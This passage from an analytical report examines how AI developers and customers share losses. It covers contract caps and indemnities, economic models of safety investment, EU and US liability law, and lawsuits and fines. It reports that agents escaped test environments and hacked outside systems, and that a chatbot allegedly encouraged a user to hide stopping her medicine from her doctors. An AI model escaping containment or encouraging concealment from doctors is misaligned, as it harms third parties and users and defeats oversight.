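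Customers did have some protection, since those that paid by use owed nothing for a model they could not use, and the standard terms allow a customer to leave at any time by giving notice. A customer that spent $4 million a year, all of it on the withdrawn models, would save about $208,000 in fees over 19 days. If moving to another model and back cost $600,000 in engineers' time (an invented figure), the customer would bear that cost and also have to pay for the replacement model.

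Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer with a minimum spending commitment would still owe the minimum if a government forced OpenAI to withdraw a model, because the agreement excuses failures caused by government action but not failures to pay. If the customer ended the agreement without proving a breach by OpenAI, any unpaid part of the minimum could become due immediately. A customer negotiating such a commitment could ask OpenAI to reduce it for every day a named model is unavailable.

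Anthropic's suspension clause also passes some of its supply risk to customers. Anthropic may suspend service if a supplier cuts it off, or if serving a customer became materially more expensive. If SpaceX ended its computing contracts with Anthropic, and Anthropic could not replace the machines in time, customers that lost access would have no claim under the standard terms.

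## Which division gives both sides reason to prevent harm?

Current contracts leave the customer with most of the loss when a model makes a mistake, which seems to give the developer little reason to prevent mistakes. But an argument that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase suggests that the split does not matter if both parties know the risk and can bargain freely, because the price adjusts. A developer that must cover its customers' losses raises its fees by the amount it expects to pay, while one that covers nothing has to charge less because customers subtract their expected losses from what the model is worth to them.

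Suppose a customer's agent has a 3% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, an expected loss of $300,000 (the dollar examples in this section are invented). If the contract makes the developer pay 60% of any loss, the developer expects to pay $180,000 a year and adds that to its fee, which offsets the $180,000 drop in the customer's expected losses. A $50,000 change to the model that would remove the risk is also worth making however the loss is split. A developer that bears the loss would make the change to save money, and a customer that bears the loss would pay the developer to make it.

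### Tsoy's model of a developer and its customers

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out a version of this argument for one developer and several competing customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give unqualified legal advice about cancellations. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every customer, and then bargains over the fee with each customer separately. Each customer then decides how much to spend on extra safety training on its own data. Finally, the customers compete by choosing how much to sell.

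In the basic version, only customers pay for accidents. The developer still has a reason to make its model safer, because customers will pay more for a safer model, but it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement would save each of ten customers $100,000, and bargaining gives the developer half of any gain. The developer can then collect $500,000 for an improvement worth $1 million. If the work costs $700,000, the developer won't do it, even though customers would together save more than that.

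Tsoy's equations show how large this shortfall can be. If customers also do some safety training of their own, and pay a flat subscription on top of the cost of running the model, then

developer's safety investment ÷ the most profitable level for the whole industry = φ^(1 ÷ (1 − ρ))

where φ is the developer's share of the gains from bargaining and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well its safety data carry over to customers' tasks. If both are one half, the developer invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The finished products need not be less safe, because in this case each customer makes up the difference. The waste is that many customers pay separately for work that the developer could have done once. If customers do no safety training of their own, nobody makes up the shortfall.

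Competition has the opposite effect on customers. They generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer product also takes sales from rivals.

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable for accidents. When the law only moves existing costs from customers to the developer, fees rise, but safety investment and profits stay the same. If the law makes the developer pay for harm that neither side paid for before, both sides gain more from preventing accidents, but AI products become less profitable, so customers sell less and have less reason to invest. The first effect is stronger if safety training can prevent most of that harm.

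The model covers ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more safety data, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that customers are alike and that access to AI doesn't drive any of them out of business. The assumption of a single developer matters less, since Tsoy argues that competition would lower fees without changing safety investment.

The assumption in the liability appendix that matters most for contracts is that the developer makes its own investment first, then bargains with each customer over both the fee and the customer's safety spending. Each side can therefore take the other's care into account when agreeing on a price.

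### When care is hidden

A customer can't watch most of a developer's safety work, and a developer can't tell whether the customer's staff read what they approve, so neither can use a fee to reward the other for that care. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) points out that users often can't tell whether a poor result came from bad luck or from the provider deliberately lowering quality.

Suppose now that the $10 million loss has a 10% chance of happening in a year. The developer can spend $200,000 to cut that chance by 4 percentage points, which saves an expected $400,000. The customer can spend $100,000 to cut it by 3 points, which saves an expected $300,000. Both measures are worth buying, but each party counts only its own share of the saving. If the developer bears a share s of the loss, then

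developer acts if s × $400,000 is at least $200,000, so s must be at least 50%

customer acts if (1 − s) × $300,000 is at least $100,000, so s must be at most about 67%

| Developer's share of the loss | Who acts | Chance of the loss | Expected loss plus cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Customer only | 7% | $800,000 |
| 50% to about 67% | Both | 3% | $600,000 |
| Above about 67% | Developer only | 6% | $800,000 |

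The fee still adjusts to the split, but it can't recover the $200,000 a year that the parties waste when one of them does nothing.

A liability cap can have the same effect as a share that is too small. If the developer owes at most $1 million, cutting the chance of the loss by 4 percentage points saves it an average of only $40,000, so it won't spend $200,000 to do so. It would need at least $5 million at stake to justify the spending. Under the usual cap of 12 months' fees, that would require a customer that pays at least $5 million a year.

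These figures assume that the developer's $200,000 helps a single customer, for example by paying someone to monitor that customer's agents. Safety training can improve the model for everyone. If the same $200,000 reduced the risk by 4 points for ten such customers, the developer would spend it even if it bore only 5% of each loss. It would also spend it under the $1 million cap, since it would save $40,000 per customer, or $400,000 in total. So a developer whose liability is capped can still have an incentive to improve a widely used model. If the contract says the developer owes nothing for wrong answers, its only remaining incentive is to protect its reputation and sales.

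Sometimes no percentage works. If the developer's measure cost $300,000, it would still be worth buying, but the developer would need to bear at least 75% of the loss. The customer would still need to bear at least a third, and those shares add up to more than the whole. A percentage split can induce both parties to act only if

(developer's cost ÷ the saving from its measure) + (customer's cost ÷ the saving from its measure) ≤ 1

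The sum is 0.83 in the original example and 1.08 in this one. As *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains, the economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that when effort is hidden and the parties' shares must add up to the whole, no sharing rule will generally lead everyone to put in the best level of effort. Each party stops spending on care when another dollar would save it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would save the two of them more than a dollar in total.

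One remedy is a penalty paid to an outsider. In the $300,000 case, the developer could pay $7.5 million after a loss, with $6.5 million going to the customer and $1 million to a charity. Both sides would then have enough at stake to take care. But the penalty would be hard to enforce, because after an accident they could together save $1 million by agreeing not to report it. Making precautions visible is usually more practical.

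### Indemnities and caps with conditions

If one side's precautions can be verified, the contract can require them instead of relying on a percentage split of the loss. Suppose the developer promises to cover the whole $10 million loss, but only if the customer had its safeguard in place. The customer would spend $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of at least $600,000. The developer, which would cover any remaining loss, would spend $200,000 to save $400,000. Both would act, even if the developer's measure cost $300,000.

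The testing requirement in Microsoft's copyright indemnity is a condition of this kind. Such a condition has to be easy to check, like "a person approved every payment above $500." A condition like "the customer supervised the agent reasonably" would give the developer a reason to dispute every claim.

A conditional indemnity that covers the customer's full loss still creates moral hazard for any conduct the condition doesn't govern. Xu and colleagues warn, for example, that insured customers may give agents more dangerous work. The customer should therefore probably keep some share of each loss.

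A cap can depend on the developer's care in the same way. Suppose the developer owes at most $1 million if it has done the agreed safety work, and the full $10 million if it has not. If the customer acts, a developer that skipped the work would face a 7% chance of owing $10 million, an expected cost of $700,000. A developer that did the work would spend $200,000 and face a 3% chance of owing $1 million, for an expected total of $230,000. The customer would bear the other $9 million and would still have good reason to act. OpenAI's exception to its cap for gross negligence is a weaker version of this because it covers only a very serious lack of care.

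*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a similar rule for organisations that run agents. The rule would cap an organisation's liability at a bond it posted in advance, but only while its agent stayed within approved limits. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply the idea to agents that operate a user's account on someone else's platform. The platform would have to admit agents that met checkable standards, such as having the user's permission and keeping an audit trail, but could refuse others. In their model, unconditional access leads the agent's developer to spend too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on others. Their simulations use assumed values, so they show how such a condition could work but not how much harm it would prevent.

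### Access to logs

Payments can depend on a condition only if there is evidence of whether it was met. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites Holmström's informativeness principle as a foundation of contract theory. The principle is that payments should depend on any evidence that reveals something new about hidden effort. A customer's logs can show whether anyone approved a payment before the agent made it, and a developer's records can show which tests it ran and what it did about the failures. In the example, the parties waste $200,000 a year when one of them fails to act, so records that prevented this would be worth up to that much to them each year.

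*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that logs and risk assessments can show whether a developer took the care expected of a prudent expert. It says a developer that ignores warning signs in its own records is arguably in a weaker position than a tugboat operator that never obtained the means of learning about a danger. Because its records could be used against it in this way, a developer could have a reason to run fewer tests or keep fewer records. A contract should therefore specify which tests each side must run and which logs it must keep, and grant access to the test results and logs.

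### Warranties as signals

Customers can learn about a model's risk from whether its developer offers a warranty, before anything goes wrong. Suppose one developer's model has a 3% chance of causing a loss each year and a rival's has a 7% chance, but customers can't tell them apart. A promise to pay $5 million after a loss would cost the safer developer an expected $150,000 a year and its rival $350,000. If customers would pay $250,000 more a year for a model with this warranty, only the safer developer would profit from offering it.

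Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, sets out three limits on such a promise. It must be large enough to compensate the customer, small enough for the developer to pay, and small enough for a court to enforce. If v is the value at stake for the customer, θ is the chance that the customer can prove a failure, and m is the largest multiple of v that a court would enforce, then

v ÷ θ ≤ promised payment ≤ the smaller of m × v and the developer's available capital

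If $1 million is at stake and the chance of proving a failure is 50%, the developer must promise to pay at least $2 million. A court that enforces warranties of up to three times the value at stake would allow that. If the chance of proof fell to 25%, the developer would have to promise at least $4 million, which is more than the $3 million the court would enforce. Bauer's formula for θ accounts for whether the checking tool uses the same model that produced the work, since the two may share errors.

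### A liability charge for each use

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, suggest that companies selling AI agents charge for each use of a model and add a liability premium, which would be higher for work that is harder to check. In their model,

cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

Advice on business strategy is harder to check than code, because a test can expose faulty code within seconds, while the results of the advice may take years to appear.

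If the developer bears 60% of losses, it could charge the customer 60% of the expected loss from each action. If changing a database has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $5 and the charge is $3. If summarising a document has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss, the charge is 3 cents. A customer that halved the risk by making a trial run before each database change would pay $1.50, provided the developer could see the trial run in the logs. The developer must also have a duty to pay its share of losses, because otherwise the charge is only a price increase.

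Developers already have much of the billing system they would need. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic deduct charges from prepaid balances when customers connect their own software to a model, and that Salesforce charges by the conversation for its Agentforce agents. Estimating the risk of each type of task would be harder and would require the tests and records that insurers use.

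However, in Tsoy's model, developers invest more in safety when they earn their profit from a flat subscription than when they add it to the price of each token, the unit of text in which developers measure use. A profit margin on each use discourages customers from using the model even when the work is worth more than it costs. A liability charge should therefore cover only the expected loss and the cost of bearing it, and the developer should earn its ordinary profit from the rest of the fee.

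### Objections to making developers pay

Developers can object that customers control how they use a model. The theory of the cheapest cost avoider partly supports them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on Steven Shavell's work, puts liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of a company that builds a chatbot without safeguards and stops it from remembering earlier messages. The chatbot then fails to connect a prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a school's map and nearby gun shops. Responsibility shifts from the model's developer towards the company that made those design choices.

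The objection is also right when one cheap measure would be enough to prevent the loss. For example, a backup with another provider would have protected PocketOS's data whatever the agent did. Training a model never to misuse a key would have been much harder. If the customer's measure makes the developer's unnecessary, the customer should bear the loss.

But where several parties can each reduce the harm, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that any party with no exposure to the loss will invest too little in preventing it. Catalini and colleagues similarly conclude that businesses deploying agents spend as little as they can on checking when they face almost no liability. The developer's share can be small if its work protects many customers. In the example with ten customers, a 5% share of each customer's loss was enough to motivate the developer, and the remaining 95%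 would still give each customer a strong reason to be careful.

Small developers have a stronger objection, because keeping enough money available to cover their share of a loss can cost more than sharing it saves. Suppose a start-up has one customer and collects $180,000 a year to bear 60% of a $10 million loss that has a 3% chance of happening. To guarantee its $6 million share, it needs another $5.82 million. If keeping that money available costs 10% a year, the start-up pays $582,000 a year, but sharing the loss saves only $200,000.

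A developer with 100 such customers, whose losses are independent, can expect three losses a year. With $48 million, enough to pay for eight losses, it could cover a year's losses in more than 99 years out of 100. Customers' charges supply $18 million of that, and keeping the other $30 million available costs $3 million a year, or $30,000 per customer. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect well-funded companies to offer stronger guarantees, while weaker ones sell low-risk services or offer no warranty. A start-up could promise to pay anyway, but, as *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out, it would have little reason to worry about losses larger than its assets.

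Exempting small developers would let them enter the market but would not make them careful. It would be better for the customer to pay for safety work directly. In the original example, the customer could pay the start-up $200,000 once an evaluator confirmed the work was done, and save an expected $400,000. The start-up would not need a large reserve. However, this arrangement works only for safety measures that an evaluator can check, and the evaluator's fee would reduce the saving.

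Customers may object too, because they may pay for cover they don't need. Suppose nine customers each have an expected loss of $10,000 a year and the tenth has one of $300,000. If the developer bears 60% of every loss and spreads the cost equally, each customer pays $23,400, but the cover is worth only $6,000 to each of the nine. If they left, the developer would have to charge the tenth customer $180,000. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a flat price.

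Charging by use would remove much of this overpayment. The developer could also make the cover optional, but customers might then buy too little, because one customer's cover gives the developer a reason to improve the model for everyone, and each customer would prefer the others to pay for it. To avoid this, the developer could accept a small share of every customer's losses in its standard terms, with a charge per use, and sell cover for a larger share to customers that want it.

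## Which losses can a contract not shift?

A developer and a customer can divide a loss between themselves almost however they like, but their agreement doesn't bind a third party. Someone injured by an AI agent's mistake never accepted their liability cap and can sue either company, or both, for the full harm. The contract matters only afterwards, when the company that paid tries to recover some of the money from the other.

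### One claim, step by step

Suppose a logistics firm's agent sends a wrong instruction to a warehouse, and falling goods injure a visitor (all the figures here are invented). The visitor sues the logistics firm, which is the developer's customer and the company she can most easily identify. A court orders it to pay her $10 million. The customer pays, then calls on whatever indemnity the developer gave it. Then

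customer's final loss = judgment − r × (the smaller of the judgment and the cap)

where r is the share of its debts that the developer can pay, which is 1 if the developer is solvent.

| Developer's promise | Developer's finances | Customer recovers | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full indemnity | Solvent | $10 million | Nothing |
| Indemnity capped at $4 million | Solvent | $4 million | $6 million |
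| Full indemnity | Bankrupt, pays 20% of its debts | $2 million | $8 million |
| Indemnity capped at $4 million | Bankrupt, pays 20% of its debts | $0.8 million | $9.2 million |
| No indemnity for this kind of loss | Any | Nothing | $10 million |

The last row is the usual one for an injury, because the large developers' standard indemnities cover little besides intellectual property.

The visitor receives $10 million in every row, provided the customer has it. If the customer has only $3 million, the developer's indemnity may not help the visitor, because the developer promised it to the customer and not to her. Some indemnities repay only what the customer has already paid out, so a customer too poor to pay the victim may never be able to claim. The visitor would have to sue the developer directly and show that it was liable to her under tort or product liability law. If she won, the developer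 could claim under the customer's indemnity to it, but by then the customer would have nothing left.

### Europe's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable for certain kinds of harm even if nobody was careless. It applies to products that first reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless they are substantially modified, and a large software update can count as a substantial modification. Since developers release new models every few months, most models in use should soon fall under the new rules.

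The Directive counts software as a product, including cloud software, and its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Hyperdimensional has described the European rules as leaving AI out, but that seems to confuse the Directive with the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that the European Commission withdrew in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). How the Directive applies to chatbots is uncertain, because the recitals also say that information is not a product. A company might argue that a harmful answer is only information, while the victim would reply that the system that produced it was unsafe.

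Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. According to the directive's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm which that behaviour causes. A notice that a model's outputs may be wrong therefore protects the developer much less against an injured person than against a customer who signed a contract containing the notice.

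The Directive also makes the companies in the chain liable "jointly and severally", which means the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company sells an app that controls home heating, built on a developer's model. The app overheats a boiler, and the fire causes €2 million of damage to a family's house. The app company is liable as the manufacturer, and the developer as the maker of a defective component. The family collects the €2 million from the developer, which has more money. If the developer's fair share is 30%, or €600,000, it can seek the other €1.4 million from the app company. But if the app company has only €400,000, the developer ends up paying €1.6 million. Each company therefore bears the risk that the others cannot pay, and a developer that prices only its own share will charge too little.

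A developer can escape liability if it proves the defect came from the app's design or from instructions the app company gave it. A hacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the developer owes, although a court may reduce the payment if the victim was at fault. A customer that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then sells it becomes a manufacturer itself. If the developer is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the company that imported the product.

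The Directive forbids contract terms that limit or exclude this liability to the injured person, and national laws may not limit or exclude it either, for example by setting a maximum. An EU country therefore could not cap AI developers' liability as the US does for nuclear operators, at least for claims under the Directive.

The Directive interferes much less between companies. It leaves the right to recover money from another liable company to national law. It also lets a company that builds a small firm's software into its product agree not to seek repayment from that firm if the software proves defective. A small firm has, roughly, fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, so no frontier developer qualifies. The Directive has no express rule on such agreements with larger suppliers. A developer's ordinary liability cap probably still limits what the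 app company can recover, depending on the country. The app company could therefore owe the family €2 million and recover only a year's fees from the developer.

### Who can use the European rules?

Only individuals can claim, and only for some losses. The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property unless the owner uses it exclusively for work. It covers destroyed data only if nobody uses the data for work. If an agent ruins a laptop and files that the owner uses both at home and for business, she can claim for the laptop but not the files. The Directive doesn't cover financial loss without injury or damage, or discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own.

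PocketOS would have recovered nothing under these rules if it had been in Europe, because it is a company and lost business data. A driver who paid more for another car would also have recovered nothing, because that loss is purely financial. Contracts and ordinary national law therefore still govern the losses that businesses most often fear from agents, such as a wrong payment or a deleted database.

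Victims who qualify will find a case easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the victim shows that it is likely, though the defendant can try to rebut this. Developers and customers therefore have a strong reason to keep good logs, since a company that cannot explain what its model did may lose because of these presumptions. A victim normally has ten years from the product's release to bring a claim, or 25 if an injury is slow to emerge, so the liability can outlast both the model and the customer's contract.

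The rules need national laws to take effect, and many countries are late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), written about two months before the deadline, found that Hungary and Croatia had finished, another 12 countries had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although its government said it would meet the deadline. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so victims in a late country will have to rely mainly on that country's existing law.

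National versions also differ in detail. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficulty of proof, which helps victims. In Germany, a court can order companies that are not being sued to produce evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a victim sues only the customer, the court could therefore order the developer to hand over its records. However, the developer could withhold trade secrets, and refusing the order would not create a presumption of a defect.

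Britain is considering a similar change. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed in October to treat software and AI systems as products and expects to finish its work in late 2027.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American tort law is mostly state law, made by judges case by case. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. In their example, a user tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended the hacking, but the developer could be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against it.

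The victim must prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused her loss, but someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI model. If someone misused the model, the developer can argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers' own published warnings about misuse weaken that argument, but van der Merwe and colleagues expect state courts to reach different conclusions, as they have on whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings.

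A court deciding what counts as reasonable care may look at voluntary standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the voluntary risk management framework published by NIST, the US standards agency, already has some legal force in this way. A contract could presumably have a similar effect. If a developer promised its customers certain safety tests and then skipped them, an injured third party could not enforce the promise, but her lawyers could offer it as evidence of what a careful developer does.

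Product liability could make cases easier to win, but only if courts accept that software is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that American courts had usually declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims. Treating software as a product also matters less in America than in Europe, because many states judge a faulty design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless.

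California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was at fault. The law creates no new liability, but it prevents a developer and a customer from leaving the victim with nobody to sue by each blaming the system.

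Congress could go further. The AI LEAD Act, which a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and ban terms in developers' contracts with customers that unreasonably limit liability. Unlike the European rules, it would apply to contracts between two companies. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It was still a discussion draft on 4 December, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

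### What victims have claimed and what they have received

The largest sums in news reports about AI lawsuits are mostly demands. The table separates these from results.

| Case | Alleged or proven harm | Did the injured party use the AI? | Sum or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Lost contracts after a false AI search summary | No | Claim for more than $110 million |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | AI search summaries linked them to scams | No | Temporary injunction |
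| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Wrong advice about a discount | Yes | Award of about C$812, with interest and fees |
| Garcia v. Character.AI | Suicide of a 14-year-old user | Yes | Settlement for an undisclosed sum |
| Wan v. OpenAI | Death of a user who stopped her epilepsy medicine | Yes | Claim |
| Joshi v. OpenAI | Death in a shooting at Florida State University | No | Claim |

Wolf River, the Minnesota solar company, alleges that Google's AI invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the company blames the summary for $25 million in lost sales in 2024, so it is claiming more than four times that year's alleged loss. A developer that entered the full $110 million in its risk register would probably overstate the cost. For a lawsuit,

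expected cost = chance of losing × likely award + cost of the defence

In a hypothetical lawsuit, a developer has a 20% chance of losing, would probably owe $25 million if it lost, and must pay $3 million in legal fees either way. Its expected cost is $8 million.

In the Munich case, a regional court ruled in June 2026 that the summaries were Google's own content, so the legal protection for search engines did not apply. Google argued that users could check the linked sources, but the court answered that the summaries would be pointless if users had to check everything, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*. Developers also tell business customers to check outputs, and this ruling suggests that such advice may not be a defence against a third party harmed by the output. However, it is an early ruling by a lower court, and Engadget's *German court holds Google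 liable for false AI Overview answers* mentions no damages. An injunction is also hard to share by contract, because Google has to stop repeating the false claims even if another party agreed to pay for them.

In both search cases, Google developed the model and ran the service, so there was no separate customer to share the loss. The same is true of the lawsuits over ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells directly to the public. Bowen Wan's parents sued on 27 October after her death, alleging that the chatbot drew up a schedule for stopping her medicine and at times encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. No court had ruled on their allegations when City News Service published *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. OpenAI has called her death heartbreaking and said the model involved is no longer available. Withdrawing a model does not end liability for any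 harm it caused while in use.

When a user dies, the company can point to how that person used the product. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI denied the allegations and blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. But Tiru Chabba, who died in the Florida shooting, had no part in the accused gunman's conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI cannot hold Chabba's widow to terms the gunman accepted, though it can argue that the shooting was unforeseeable or that ChatGPT did not cause it. The same applies to James Gates, who alleges that his wife used ChatGPT to plan to poison him.

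The number of these cases is growing. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), citing Reuters, noted that eight American states have also filed separate lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT harmed users. These cases show that a developer should expect legal costs from deaths and injuries. They provide little evidence yet of how large an award might be, because a settlement for an undisclosed sum gives others no figure to use.

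### Fines and the European inquiries

A regulator fines the company that broke the rules and is not bound by that company's contracts. The company may hold an indemnity from someone else, but courts often refuse to enforce a promise to pay a penalty, particularly for deliberate wrongdoing, because the penalty would no longer punish the wrongdoer. BP had given Transocean a very broad indemnity, but it did not cover Transocean's civil penalties after the Deepwater Horizon spill. If a regulator fines a bank because its chatbot misled savers, the bank usually can't pass the fine on to the developer, because the developer never promised to cover fines.

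AI Central reports that QBE, a large insurer, has added cover for fines under the EU's AI Act, but only for policyholders that can show they followed the Act's governance rules. This largely limits the cover to companies that tried to comply and failed, for which the objection to insuring fines is weakest. National law determines whether the insurer may pay.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $67 billion, and the maximum fine for a company with that turnover would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, and neither an indemnity nor an insurance policy can lift that restriction.

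The first serious test of these powers may concern accidents during testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

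Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. The developers could reply that they meant the tests to stay inside a closed environment, and that an escape does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. However, the conditions were real for the owner of the hacked system, and if the exemption covered every escape, a developer would face the least regulation when its safeguards had failed completely. The case for exemption is also weaker for a model that was already on sale when it was tested.

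Even if the lawyers are right, the exemption protects developers only from the AI Act. The owner of a hacked system could still sue for negligence. Only individuals can claim under the new product liability rules, so a company or public body could not use them, including the Australian agency whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent breached.

### How much freedom should the two companies have?

The argument for letting companies divide losses as they like is that they can negotiate a fee that reflects the split. Weil and Arnold add that this freedom reduces wasteful lawsuits. They expect such lawsuits to be most troublesome in fields such as healthcare, where people are often harmed even when everyone has taken proper care. They also think publishing more about models' risks would improve the bargains, since customers can't price a danger they don't know about.

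Hyperdimensional also argues that an agreed payment could be more generous and more predictable than a court award, because court awards depend heavily on luck and some states limit them. It concedes that customers have little or no power to negotiate standard software terms, and suggests that lawmakers could set minimum standards for AI contracts, as they do for insurance policies. Minimum standards seem better for small businesses than complete freedom of contract, because a florist can only accept the terms or go to another developer with similar ones, while a bank that spends millions of dollars a year with a developer can have its lawyers change the cap.

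The argument from bargaining fails altogether when the loss falls on an outsider, because the outsider has no say in the contract and the two companies can profit at the outsider's expense. Suppose a model's use creates a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million injury to third parties, an expected loss of $1 million (invented figures). If the contract could make the customer the only company victims could sue, and the customer had $5 million in assets, the two companies would together face an expected cost of only $50,000. The other $950,000 would fall on the victims. The companies could share that saving through a lower fee, and the developer would have almost no financial reason to spend $200,000 on a safeguard that halved the risk, even though the safeguard would reduce expected harm by $500,000 a year.

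If the victims can also sue the developer, and the developer has $100 million to pay them, the companies face the full $1 million again and the safeguard is worth buying. The customer can still agree to repay the developer, but the developer now has to consider whether the customer can afford to. The developer might require the customer to carry insurance, limit what the customer's agents may do, or charge the customer more.

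## Can insurers or governments take losses that companies cannot pay?

A victim's right to sue a developer is worth no more than the developer can pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it may cause. This leaves victims short of money after an accident, and it also weakens the company's reasons for preventing one. If p is the yearly chance of an accident, L the damage and A everything the company has to lose, then

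expected cost to the company = p × (the smaller of L and A)

Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage (the examples in this section use invented figures). The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only $200 billion, so its own expected cost is $200 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $100 million. If the safeguard cost $300 million a year, the developer would not buy it, whereas a developer worth $1 trillion would, because it would save the full $500 million.

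### How large are the largest developers?

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives a value of about $2 trillion, which matches the opening price of $111.50 and the larger share count.

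Anthropic's shareholders could lose the full $1.1 trillion their shares are worth, so in principle they have good reason to worry about a $1 trillion accident. But victims couldn't collect that much, because the share price reflects expected profits, and a disaster could destroy those expectations within hours. Anthropic's cash is a better guide to what it could pay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September and raised another $107.3 billion in November, for a total of about $239 billion before fees and later spending. It also owes $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within 12 months, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with victims for whatever was left.

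The table compares these resources with four losses. The figures for Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19 come from *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025).

| Damage | Share that $239 billion in cash would cover | Share that $1.1 trillion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion (Anthropic's copyright settlement) | All | All |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | All | All |
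| $1 trillion (invented) | 24% | All |
| $16 trillion (cost of COVID-19 to the United States) | 1.5% | 7% |

Friedman wrote in October 2025 that no AI company was likely to be able to pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the COVID-19 pandemic. A year later, Anthropic probably could pay for a Katrina. The richest developers now become judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, when losses reach several hundred billion dollars. A start-up with a few million dollars can be judgment-proof after one serious injury.

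### What insurers sold in late 2026

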